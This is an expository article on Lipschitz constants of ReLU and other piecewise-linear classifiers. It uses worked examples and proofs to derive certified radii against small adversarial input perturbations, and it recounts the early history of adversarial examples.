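# The Lipschitz constant of piecewise-linear classifiers as a bound on adversarial input perturbation

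## Piecewise-linear classifiers and small adversarial changes to their inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a file, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers change their answer when someone alters the input very slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to see. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a classifier's numerical output can change as the input changes, and one can use it to compute a distance around a given input within which the predicted class provably stays the same. A piecewise-linear classifier, such as a neural network built from the very common ReLU unit, applies one of finitely many linear formulas to each input, and its Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest formula.

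### Scores, hyperplanes and pieces

A classifier typically computes a real-valued score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. With two classes, the classifier can use a single score, equal to one class's score minus the other's. The sign of this single score determines the class, and its absolute value is the margin.

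The simplest score is an affine function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, such as 3x1 + 4x2 − 3. The inputs at which an affine function equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and the analogous flat surface for more. The vector of weights, here (3, 4), is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and any vector perpendicular to the hyperplane is called a normal. A step of (4, −3) is parallel to the line and changes the score by 12 − 12 = 0, while an equally long step of (3, 4) is perpendicular to it and changes the score by 9 + 16 = 25.

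ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, with a single input z, ReLU(2z − 4) is zero up to z = 2 and then rises with slope 2. Its graph bends at z = 2 without a jump, and the function is affine on each side. With more inputs, the bend lies along a hyperplane, and the unit is "off" (its output is zero) on one side and "on" on the other.

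Two such units make a small classifier that is easy to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3

The class is positive where f > 0 and negative where f < 0. At the input (2, 0), the first unit outputs 6 and the second outputs 0, so the score is 6 − 0 − 3 = 3. The first unit bends along the line x2 = −¾x1 and the second along x2 = ¾x1. These lines cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges.

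| Wedge | First unit | Second unit | Formula for f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, containing (2, 0) | on | off | 3x1 + 4x2 − 3 | (3, 4) |
| Top | on | on | 6x1 − 3 | (6, 0) |
| Left | off | on | 3x1 − 4x2 − 3 | (3, −4) |
| Bottom | off | off | −3 | (0, 0) |

A piece is a wedge together with its formula, and its gradient is the vector of input coefficients in that formula. In the top wedge, the x2 terms of the two units cancel and the x1 terms add up to 6x1. The formulas of neighbouring wedges are equal on their shared border. For instance, on the line x2 = ¾x1, the right wedge's formula becomes 3x1 + 3x1 − 3, which equals the top wedge's 6x1 − 3.

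The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f = 0. In the top wedge it runs down the line x1 = ½ to the point (½, ⅜). There it enters the right wedge and follows the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 3 down and to the right indefinitely. f is positive everywhere to the right of this bent line. The left and bottom wedges contain no boundary because f is at most −3 in both.

*On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2024) defines a function as continuous and piecewise-linear if it is continuous and finitely many closed regions, overlapping at most along their boundaries, cover the input space, with one affine formula (linear plus a constant) on each. Every ReLU network computes such a function, whatever its depth, because composing piecewise-linear functions yields another one. Conversely, for any continuous piecewise-linear score, some ReLU network computes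 it exactly. Results about these functions therefore apply to ReLU networks, and vice versa.

In a deeper network, a unit in the second layer receives an input that is affine on each region the first layer made, and it can divide those regions again. Each piece is identified by which units are on and which are off, which *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls an activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, described by a finite list of linear inequalities. Two patterns may share a formula, so there can be more patterns than distinct formulas. Either number can be very large, since Goujon and colleagues show that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

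### How to measure a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within some size limit, chosen to alter the predicted class. The altered input is an adversarial example. Two measures of the perturbation's size are used most often.

A perturbation radius is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it refers to. In an image of four grey pixels, with brightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white), someone might brighten the first pixel by 0.03 and darken the second by 0.04. The ℓ2 norm of this change is its Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.04. If all four pixels change by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm grows to 0.08. The gap widens with the number of pixels. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a change of 0.04 to every pixel has an ℓ2 norm of 1.12.

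Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 change that nobody would notice, while a small ℓ2 change concentrated on a few pixels may be easy to see. Researchers use these norms because they are simple to state and reason about.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attackers evaded simple filters before anyone studied adversarial examples against neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004 and says that in 2013 two teams independently found an effective general method for generating them.

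One of them came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered classifiers that compute a continuous score and compare it with a threshold. Their simulated attacker uses the score's gradient to lower the score of a malicious input, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They tested this attack on detectors that identify malicious PDF files from counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing content tends to break the file. A linear detector, set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, almost always missed the malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. This is because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attacker can keep adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reaches the cap,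 then move on to the next.

The changes in earlier work were few and did not need to be invisible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced invisible changes, and the term "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the change of smallest ℓ2 norm that would move an image into a chosen class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They got AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising photographs, to classify pictures of various objects as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

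Their experiments on handwritten digits show that adversarial changes can be far smaller than random noise and still do more damage to accuracy. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Random noise of size 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A short step in a chosen direction can cross the decision boundary, while even a long step in a random direction usually does not.

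Depth or complexity alone does not explain this vulnerability, because linear classifiers in the same experiments were about as vulnerable as deeper networks. One linear classifier lost all its accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) likewise objects to reading the results as a flaw of deep networks in particular. In the 2013 experiments, Szegedy and colleagues also trained a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights, which gave it a gentler slope. It took an average distortion of 0.14 to remove all its accuracy, but its test error was 20%, compared with 7.4% for the lightly penalised version.

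Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in convolutional image networks with random, untrained weights, typical inputs have, with high probability, an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of the order of the input's own length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The theorem covers smoothed versions of ReLU, and earlier work had established a similar result for ReLU networks without convolutions. The proof reverses the reasoning used in certification. Because the score is modest and the gradient is large and nearly constant nearby, a short step down the gradient must bring the score to zero.

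*T-VSS* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that process images and text together, describes those models as highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### The Lipschitz constant as a limit on slope

What makes a short step dangerous is a steep score, and the Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on steepness. A score f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

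holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for the norm of the change, so the constant depends on the norm. For ReLU(2z − 4) it is 2, the steeper of the two slopes. This is a global constant, valid over all inputs. Over the stretch below z = 2 the function is flat, and its local constant there is 0. Some functions have no global constant (z² keeps getting steeper), but a piecewise-linear function always has one, because it has only finitely many slopes.

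The classifier's score has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but its class label does not. The inputs (1.001, 0) and (0.999, 0) lie 0.002 apart, on either side of the small classifier's boundary. Between them, the score goes from 0.003 to −0.003, a change of three times the distance. The label, written as +1 or −1, changes by 1,000 times the distance. That ratio grows without limit as the two inputs move closer together on opposite sides of the boundary, so no finite L can bound it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled constants, therefore use "Lipschitz classifier" as shorthand for a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz.

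A large margin does not show that a classifier is robust unless it is also known how quickly the margin can fall as the input changes. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard 56-layer network around one small photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. A second network, designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, is guaranteed to keep its prediction on the same photograph out to a distance of 0.24.

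Szegedy and colleagues had already connected the Lipschitz constant to adversarial examples and bounded AlexNet's constant layer by layer. They noted that a small bound guarantees that no adversarial example exists nearby, but a large bound does not prove that one exists.

### Attacks, certificates and correctness

A classifier is robust at an input, for a given radius, if every input within that radius gets the same class. An attack can disprove robustness by finding a counterexample. For example, moving the input (2, 0) of the small classifier to (1.6, −0.5) changes the score to 4.8 − 2 − 3 = −0.2, which flips the class. The move has length √0.41, or about 0.64, so the classifier is not robust at (2, 0) for a radius of 0.65. The attack does not establish whether it is robust for a radius of 0.6, or even 0.3.

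Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. When Biggio and colleagues first ran their attack on neural networks, the networks seemed much more robust than the linear detectors because the score was so flat far from the boundary that gradient descent could not get started. Once they added a term that drew the malicious file towards the typical features of harmless ones, the attack succeeded far more often against the same kind of network. Defences that seemed robust have repeatedly failed against better attacks. NIST cites one team that got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences.

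A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the classifier's prediction, whether it comes from a known attack or one not yet invented. This certified radius may well be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, and a classifier can be hard to fool in practice even if no one can prove it. Linear classifiers, by contrast, are easy to certify because the distance from an input to the boundary has a simple exact formula, but the certified radii are tiny if the margins are small.

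Correctness is separate from both. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate at that image proves only that the classifier will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which isn't available to any current method.

Researchers measure accuracy and robustness together with certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. This is a lower bound on the share that is both correctly labeled and robust at that radius, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack within the radius succeeds on 20 of those 90, and 60 of the 90 are certified. Then between 60 and 70 of the images are both correctly labeled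 and robust, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow that range.

To certify an input, one finds the Lipschitz constant of the score, or an upper bound on it, measures the margin at the input, and divides the margin by the constant or bound to get a radius. One then checks that the constant and the radius refer to the same norm and that the constant was not underestimated, because an underestimate would make the radius too large. A certifier that never overstates the safe radius is called sound. For the small classifier at (2, 0), the margin is 3, but the constant is still unknown.

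## Deriving the Lipschitz constant from the hyperplane normals

The classifier f(x) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3 has four linear pieces, and its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient among them. The same rule holds for every continuous piecewise-linear score defined on the whole input space. The proof bounds the change in score within one piece, then adds up the changes along a straight line that crosses several pieces.

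### The slope of one piece

The graph of a score with two inputs is a surface whose height z above each input (x1, x2) is the score there. For z = 3x1 + 4x2 − 3, the surface is a tilted plane. Rearranging the formula gives 3x1 + 4x2 − z = 3, so the vector of coefficients (3, 4, −1) is normal to the plane in the three-dimensional space with coordinates (x1, x2, z).

With any number of inputs, a hyperplane in that larger space has an equation of the form

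n · x + m · z = c

Here n is a vector with one entry per input, m and c are numbers, and n · x is the dot product of n and x. The normal is (n, m). If m is not zero, solving for z gives z = −(n/m) · x + c/m. The gradient is therefore g = −n/m, and its length, the slope, is ‖n‖/|m|. For the normal (3, 4, −1), the gradient is (3, 4) and the slope is √(9 + 16) = 5. The normal (6, 8, −2) is perpendicular to the same plane and gives the same slope, because the factor of 2 cancels. If m is zero, the hyperplane is vertical, so it cannot be the graph of a score.

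The constant c moves the plane up or down without tilting it, so it has no effect on the slope.

### The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

When an input moves by δ inside one piece, the score changes by exactly g · δ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits that change in terms of two lengths:

|g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖

If g is zero, both sides are zero. Otherwise, split δ into a part along g and a remainder. Let t = (g · δ)/‖g‖² and r = δ − t·g. Then g · r = g · δ − t‖g‖² = 0, so r is perpendicular to g, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

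‖δ‖² = t²‖g‖² + ‖r‖² ≥ t²‖g‖² = (g · δ)²/‖g‖²

Multiplying by ‖g‖² and taking square roots gives the inequality. This derivation drops only the ‖r‖² term, so the two sides are equal exactly when r is zero, that is, when δ is parallel to g.

In the right wedge of the small classifier, the gradient is g = (3, 4), and the step (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and points along g. It changes the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and no step of length 1 inside the wedge changes it by more. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) uses the same fact to find the highest value an affine formula can reach near an input. The perturbation ε·g/‖g‖ raises the formula's value by ε‖g‖, the largest increase possible with a perturbation of length at most ε.

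A score with a single affine formula g·x + b has Lipschitz constant ‖g‖. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the score changes by at most ‖g‖ times the length of a step, and a step along g attains this bound.

### From one piece to all of them

When two inputs lie in different pieces, no single dot product gives the change in score, but we can still add up the changes along the straight line between them.

Call the inputs x and y, and write the points between them as x + t(y − x), with t running from 0 to 1. Assume that each region contains its own border and is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. (One can always cut a region that isn't convex into smaller ones that are.) Then each region meets the segment from x to y in a single closed interval, which may be empty or just a point. As *Verified two-sided bounds for the inf-sup constant of the divergence* (2026)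 argues, the ends of these intervals cut the segment into finitely many parts, each inside one region. Let the cuts be at 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₚ = 1, and let gᵢ be the gradient on part i. Since f is continuous, it has the same value at the end of one part as at the start of the next, so the changes add up to the total:

f(y) − f(x) = Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) gᵢ · (y − x)

Cauchy-Schwarz bounds each term, and the fractions tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁ add up to 1, so

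|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) ‖gᵢ‖ ‖y − x‖ ≤ max ‖gᵢ‖ · ‖y − x‖

Hence L is at most the length of the longest gradient.

On the small classifier, the line segment from (6, 3) to (−6, 3) passes through three wedges. It leaves the right wedge at (4, 3) and enters the left one at (−4, 3).

| Part of the line | Length | Gradient | Change in score | Cauchy-Schwarz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right wedge | 2 | (3, 4) | −6 | 10 |
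| Top wedge | 8 | (6, 0) | −48 | 48 |
| Left wedge | 2 | (3, −4) | −6 | 10 |
| Whole line | 12 | | −60 | 68 |

The score falls from 27 to −33, a change of 60. The bounds for the parts add up to 68, and the length of the longest gradient times the whole distance is 6 × 12 = 72. The bound is exact in the top wedge because the line runs parallel to the gradient there. In the other two wedges, the line runs at an angle to the gradient, so the score changes by less than the bound.

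It remains to show that L is no smaller than the longest gradient. Call that gradient g*. Its region has an interior, so one can choose a point inside it and take a short step of length s along g* without leaving. The score changes by s‖g*‖, which is ‖g*‖ times the length of the step, and no constant below ‖g*‖ allows this. In the top wedge, for instance, moving from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) raises the score from −3 to 0, a change of 3 over a distance of 0.5. Together the two halves give

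L = max ‖gᵢ‖

and for the small classifier, with gradients of length 5, 6, 5 and 0, the constant is 6. Avant and Morgansen prove the result in this way for functions with several outputs, where a matrix takes the place of the gradient and its spectral norm the place of the length.

Another proof deals directly with the bends, where f has no gradient. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) assigns to each such point the set of all weighted averages of the nearby gradients, and shows that the largest norm in any of these sets is the Lipschitz constant. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) derives from this the rule that the constant is the largest gradient norm among the pieces. The rule follows because a weighted average of gradients is never longer than the longest of them. On the line between the right and top wedges, the set is the segment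 from (3, 4) to (6, 0), whose midpoint (4.5, 2) has length about 4.9. At the origin, where all four wedges meet, the set is a rhombus with the four gradients as corners, and the corner (6, 0) is its farthest point from zero.

At a bend, software can still return a slope that belongs to none of the function's linear pieces. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. The machine-learning library PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0.

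### Continuity, finitely many pieces and a convex domain

The rule can fail if the function is not continuous. The step function that is 0 for negative z and 1 from z = 0 onwards has two flat pieces, so its longest gradient has length 0. But it has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at z = 0, just as the class label jumps at the decision boundary. The proof breaks down where it adds up the changes within each piece, because that sum leaves out any jump between pieces.

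ReLU networks are always continuous, but other piecewise-linear constructions need a continuity check. In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) designed a piecewise-linear soft-max function, which turns a list of values into probabilities of picking each item and favours the highest. They bound its Lipschitz constant with the same segment argument, which required them to prove that neighbouring formulas agree wherever two items swap places in the ranking and wherever an item falls so far behind the best one that its probability becomes zero.

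The number of pieces must also be finite, or at least the gradients must have a common upper limit. For example, the straight segments joining (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on have slopes 1, 3, 5 and so on, which grow without limit. Only a few pieces matter around any one input, so Cauchy-Schwarz still gives a local constant there. *A (k+1)-Slope Theorem for the k-Dimensional Infinite Group Relaxation* (2011) uses the inequality this way for functions that may have infinitely many pieces. To extend the local constant at the origin to the whole space, it also uses subadditivity, which means that the value at a sum is never more than the sum of the values.

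The last condition is that the set of allowed inputs must be convex. A steeper version of an example from Ovchinnikov's *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2002) shows why. Suppose the allowed inputs are those with x2 ≤ 4|x1|, which excludes a narrow V-shaped notch above the origin. The score is x2 where both coordinates are positive or zero, and 0 elsewhere. It is continuous on the allowed inputs, and its gradients, (0, 1) and (0, 0), have length at most 1. But the score is 4 at (1, 4) and 0 at (−1, 4), which are 2 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 2. The proof fails because the segment between these inputs crosses the notch, where the score is undefined, so its changes along the segment can't be summed.

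Neither Jordan and Dimakis nor Splittgerber lists convexity among the conditions of the theorem, and the notch is a counterexample to both statements as written. The omission doesn't affect their algorithms, because they search polyhedra, which are convex. Most inputs also come from a convex set, such as the box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The set of realistic photographs is not convex, because the midpoint between two photographs is a blend of both. A safe constant for such a set has to account for every piece that the segments between its members cross, even if no realistic photograph lies in that piece.

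In some cases the bound holds despite a gap in the domain. *Verified two-sided bounds for the inf-sup constant of the divergence* deals with a function that equals zero both where the segment first leaves the domain and where it finally returns, so the stretch between those points contributes no change.

### Three kinds of hyperplane

A piecewise-linear classifier involves hyperplanes of three kinds, and mixing up their normals leads to wrong constants.

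In each region, the classifier's score is g · x + b, where g is the gradient. The graph of this piece is a hyperplane in the space of inputs and score together, and its normal can be written as (g, −1), which contains the whole gradient. The bends, where neighbouring regions meet, and the decision boundary, where the score is zero, both lie in the input space. Within a region, the decision boundary is part of the hyperplane g · x + b = 0, which has normal g. *GraN-GAN* (2021), a paper on training image generators, compares this with logistic regression. That linear classifier applies one set of weights to all inputs, whereas a piecewise-linear network has a separate set of effective weights for each region.

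The decision boundary gives the direction of a gradient but not its length. In the right wedge, the boundary is the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 3. Doubling the score does not move this line, but it doubles every gradient and therefore the Lipschitz constant L. So L cannot be calculated from the predicted classes alone, even if they are known for every possible input.

The normals of the bends can also give the wrong constant. In the small classifier, the vector (3, 4) is normal to the first unit's bend. It is also the gradient in the right wedge, and normal to the decision boundary there, because only the first unit is on in that wedge and its output enters the score with a coefficient of 1. The gradient in the top wedge is (6, 0), which is normal to neither bend. The two bend normals, (3, 4) and (−3, 4), both have length 5, so using that length as the constant would give 5 instead of 6, and a certificate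 based on 5 could give too large a radius.

At a bend, the gradient can change only along the bend's normal. Suppose two neighbouring pieces have gradients g and h, and let v be the difference between any two points on the face they share. The two formulas agree at both points, so g · v = h · v, and therefore (h − g) · v = 0. Since this holds for every direction v along the face, h − g is perpendicular to the face, which makes it a multiple of the face's normal.

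The gradient of the small classifier changes by (6, 0) − (3, 4) = (3, −4) from the right wedge to the top one, and this change is −1 times the second unit's normal, (−3, 4). It changes by (3, −4) − (6, 0) = (−3, −4) from the top wedge to the left one, which is −1 times the first unit's normal. Given one gradient, we can find all the others by moving from region to region and adding these changes.

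The surface folds upwards at a face if the change in gradient has a positive dot product with a normal that points from the old region into the new one, and downwards if the product is negative. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) proves that f is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases along any straight line, exactly when this product is zero or positive at every face. In the small classifier, the product is (3, 4) · (3, 4) = 25 from the bottom wedge to the right one and (3, −4) · (−3, 4) = −25 from the right wedge to the top one, so the classifier is neither convex nor concave.

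### The gradients of a ReLU network

For a network with one hidden layer, the gradients follow directly from the weights. Such a network computes

f(x) = Σ cₖ ReLU(wₖ · x + bₖ) + b

where k runs over the hidden units. Unit k bends along the hyperplane wₖ · x + bₖ = 0, with normal wₖ. On the side where the unit is on, it adds cₖwₖ to the gradient, and on the other side it adds nothing. The gradient of a piece is therefore the sum of cₖwₖ over the units that are on there, and L is the length of the longest such sum.

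In the small classifier, c₁w₁ = (3, 4) and c₂w₂ = −(−3, 4) = (3, −4). The sum is (0, 0) when neither unit is on, (3, 4) when only the first is on, (3, −4) when only the second is on, and (6, 0) when both are on.

A quicker estimate treats each unit separately. Each has a normal of length 5, so each can change the score by at most 5 times the distance the input moves, and together by at most 10 times. This bound is valid but larger than the true constant of 6. It would be exact only if both contributions pointed in the same direction, but here their x2 parts cancel.

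The Lipschitz constant depends on the coefficients cₖ as well as the normals. Adding the second unit instead of subtracting it leaves the bends in the same places, but the gradient in the top wedge becomes (3, 4) + (−3, 4) = (0, 8) and the constant rises from 6 to 8.

Only combinations of units that can be on together count toward the Lipschitz constant. *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (2021) counts an activation pattern as a region only if some input produces it. The biases bₖ do not appear in any gradient, but they determine which patterns have such an input. For example, with a single input x, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1) has both units on between −1 and 1, where its slope is 1 + 1 = 2, so its constant is 2. ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has the same weights, but the first unit is on only above 1 and the second only below −1. The two units are never on together, so the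 constant is 1.

A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. In *Stable parameterization of continuous and piecewise-linear functions*, Goujon, Campos and Unser (2023) point out that finding the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, which means that no known method stays fast on all large cases.

In deeper networks, the gradient of a piece is a product of matrices instead of a simple sum. Jordan and Dimakis compute it backwards from the output. They start with the coefficients of the last layer, set the entries of units that are off to zero, multiply by the transpose of those units' weight matrix, and repeat until they reach the input. The bends of the deeper units are no longer straight. For example, if the small classifier's score f feeds into another ReLU, the new unit bends where f = 0, which is the line x1 = ½ in the top wedge and the line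 3x1 + 4x2 = 3 in the right one. The bend's normal changes from (6, 0) to (3, 4) between the two wedges. Such surfaces are called "bent hyperplanes". On each straight section, the gradient still jumps by a multiple of that section's normal.

### Scores written as maxima and minima

Some piecewise-linear scores come as maxima and minima of affine formulas instead of sums of ReLUs, and every such score on a convex domain can be written in this way. Ovchinnikov proves that it equals a maximum of several minima, using only the affine formulas of its own pieces. For the small classifier the result is

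f(x) = max( min(3x1 + 4x2 − 3, 6x1 − 3), min(3x1 − 4x2 − 3, −3) )

At (2, 0) the first minimum is min(3, 9) = 3 and the second is min(3, −3) = −3, so the maximum is 3, as it should be.

To construct the expression, Ovchinnikov takes, for each input a, the minimum of the formulas whose values at a are at least f(a). At (1, 2), where f = 3, the formulas of the right, top, left and bottom wedges have the values 8, 3, −8 and −3, so the right and top formulas form the first minimum above. At (−1, −2), where f = −3, the values are −14, −9, 2 and −3, so the left and bottom formulas form the second. Each minimum equals f at the input used to construct it and never exceeds f anywhere else, so the maximum of these minima over all inputs a is f. Only finitely many different minima occur, because there are only finitely many formulas.

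The claim that the minima never exceed f depends on a lemma about segments. For any two inputs a and b, some piece has a formula g · x + e that is at most f(a) at a and at least f(b) at b. The lemma also gives another proof of the upper bound on L, since f(b) − f(a) ≤ g · (b − a) ≤ ‖g‖ ‖b − a‖. Exchanging a and b bounds f(a) − f(b) in the same way.

The domain must be convex here too. In Ovchinnikov's original example, the notch is wider and inputs are limited to x2 ≤ |x1|. The score is again x2 where both coordinates are positive or zero, and 0 elsewhere. The two formulas, x2 and 0, take the values 1 and 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so any expression built from their maxima and minima gives the same result at both inputs. But the score is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (−1, 1).

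If a score is in max-min form, we can bound its Lipschitz constant without finding its regions. Suppose u and v both have Lipschitz constants of at most K, and u is the larger at x. Then max(u, v)(x) = u(x) ≤ u(y) + K‖x − y‖ ≤ max(u, v)(y) + K‖x − y‖. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so max(u, v) also has a constant of at most K, and a similar argument works for minima. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2025) states this rule for functions on an interval. Applying the rule from the inside out shows that L is at most the largest coefficient norm in the expression, which is 6 for the one above.

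This bound can be far too large if the expression contains formulas that never determine the score. For example, max(x, min(x − 1, 100x)) contains a slope of 100, but the minimum is at most x − 1, which is always less than x. The expression therefore equals x and has constant 1. The largest norm among the formulas that coincide with the score on some region is exactly L. Ovchinnikov's construction uses only these formulas.

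### Other norms

In this argument, only the Cauchy-Schwarz bound inside each piece and the choice of the steepest direction depend on Euclidean length. Cutting a segment into parts works in any norm, because the lengths of the parts add up to the length of the segment.

For perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value, the replacement for Cauchy-Schwarz takes one line:

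|g · δ| ≤ Σ |gᵢ| |δᵢ| ≤ ‖δ‖∞ · Σ |gᵢ| = ‖g‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The two sides are equal when every input value changes by the same amount, up where the gradient's entry is positive and down where it is negative.

This is a special case of Hölder's inequality,

|g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and ‖δ‖_p is the p-th root of Σ |δᵢ|^p. If either vector is zero there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, rescale both vectors so that ‖g‖_q = ‖δ‖_p = 1, which changes both sides by the same factor. For any non-negative numbers a and b, Young's inequality states that ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q. Applying it to each product |δᵢ||gᵢ| and adding up gives a total of at most 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = q = 2 the result is Cauchy-Schwarz, and the ℓ∞ case is the limit as p grows and q approaches 1.

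Every norm has a dual norm, which Jordan and Dimakis define for a vector g as the largest value of g · δ over all δ of norm at most 1. The Lipschitz constant for perturbations in a given norm is the largest dual norm among the gradients of the pieces. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.

| Wedge | Gradient | ℓ2 norm, for ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ1 norm, for ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
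| Right, containing (2, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 7 |
| Top | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Left | (3, −4) | 5 | 7 |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The small classifier has constant 6 for ℓ2 perturbations and 7 for ℓ∞ perturbations, and a different piece is steepest in each case. A gradient with one nonzero entry, like (6, 0), has the same length in ℓ1 and ℓ2, while one with several nonzero entries is longer in ℓ1. Lowering both inputs by 0.1 from (2, 0) reduces the score from 3 to 2.3, a drop of 7 times the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation.

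The gap between the two constants can be much wider for images. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the absolute values of the gradient's entries and a vector of ones gives ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂, where d is the number of inputs. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, √d is 28, so the ℓ∞ constant can be up to 28 times the ℓ2 constant. The ratio reaches 28 if the steepest piece depends equally strongly on every pixel.

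## From the constant to a guaranteed radius

At the input (2, 0), the classifier f(x) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3 has a margin of 3, and its Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 perturbations is 6. Dividing the margin by the constant gives a certified radius of 0.5, because the score cannot fall by 3 over a shorter distance. With more than two classes, the calculation must also account for the fact that a rival's score can rise while the winning score falls.

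### Two classes

Let f be a score with Lipschitz constant L in some norm. If ‖δ‖ < |f(x)|/L, then f(x + δ) has the same sign as f(x).

To prove this, suppose first that f(x) is positive. The perturbation can lower the score by at most L‖δ‖, so

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L‖δ‖ > f(x) − f(x) = 0

If f(x) is negative, the same argument applies to −f, which has the same constant. The proof also works if L is only an upper bound on the constant, but a larger L gives a smaller radius. Treating the small classifier's two units separately gave a bound of 10 instead of 6, which reduces the certified radius at (2, 0) to 0.3.

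The true distance from (2, 0) to the decision boundary is 0.6. In the right wedge the boundary is the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 3, and the shortest route to it runs along its normal, (3, 4), and ends at (1.64, −0.48). The rest of the boundary, in the top wedge, is more than 1.5 away. So the classifier is robust at (2, 0) for every radius below 0.6, and the certificate proves this up to 0.5. The certificate falls short because the score drops by only 5 per unit of distance along this route, while the constant of 6 comes from the top wedge, which is 1.2 away at its nearest point. (A constant that holds only near the input can avoid this loss.)

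For ℓ∞ perturbations the constant is 7, and the certified radius is 3/7, or about 0.43. This radius is exact, since lowering both inputs by 3/7 brings the score to 0. The path to that point stays inside the right wedge, which is the steepest piece in this norm. In general, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary when the score falls at the full rate L along the whole of some straight path to it.

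Limits on the allowed inputs can increase the true distance but cannot reduce it. If x2 could not be negative, the point (1.64, −0.48) would not be allowed. The nearest allowed boundary point would be (1, 0), at a distance of 1, so the certificate of 0.5 would still be valid.

### Linear classifiers and support vector machines

A linear score f(x) = w · x + b has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖, so its certified ℓ2 radius is |w · x + b|/‖w‖. This radius is the exact distance to the boundary, because the perturbation δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖² has length |f(x)|/‖w‖ and changes the score by w · δ = −f(x), which brings the score to zero.

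A basic support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to find the hyperplane that separates the two classes of training examples and lies as far as possible from the nearest example. In the literature on support vector machines, "margin" means this distance, but here it means a difference between scores, which for a linear classifier is ‖w‖ times the distance.

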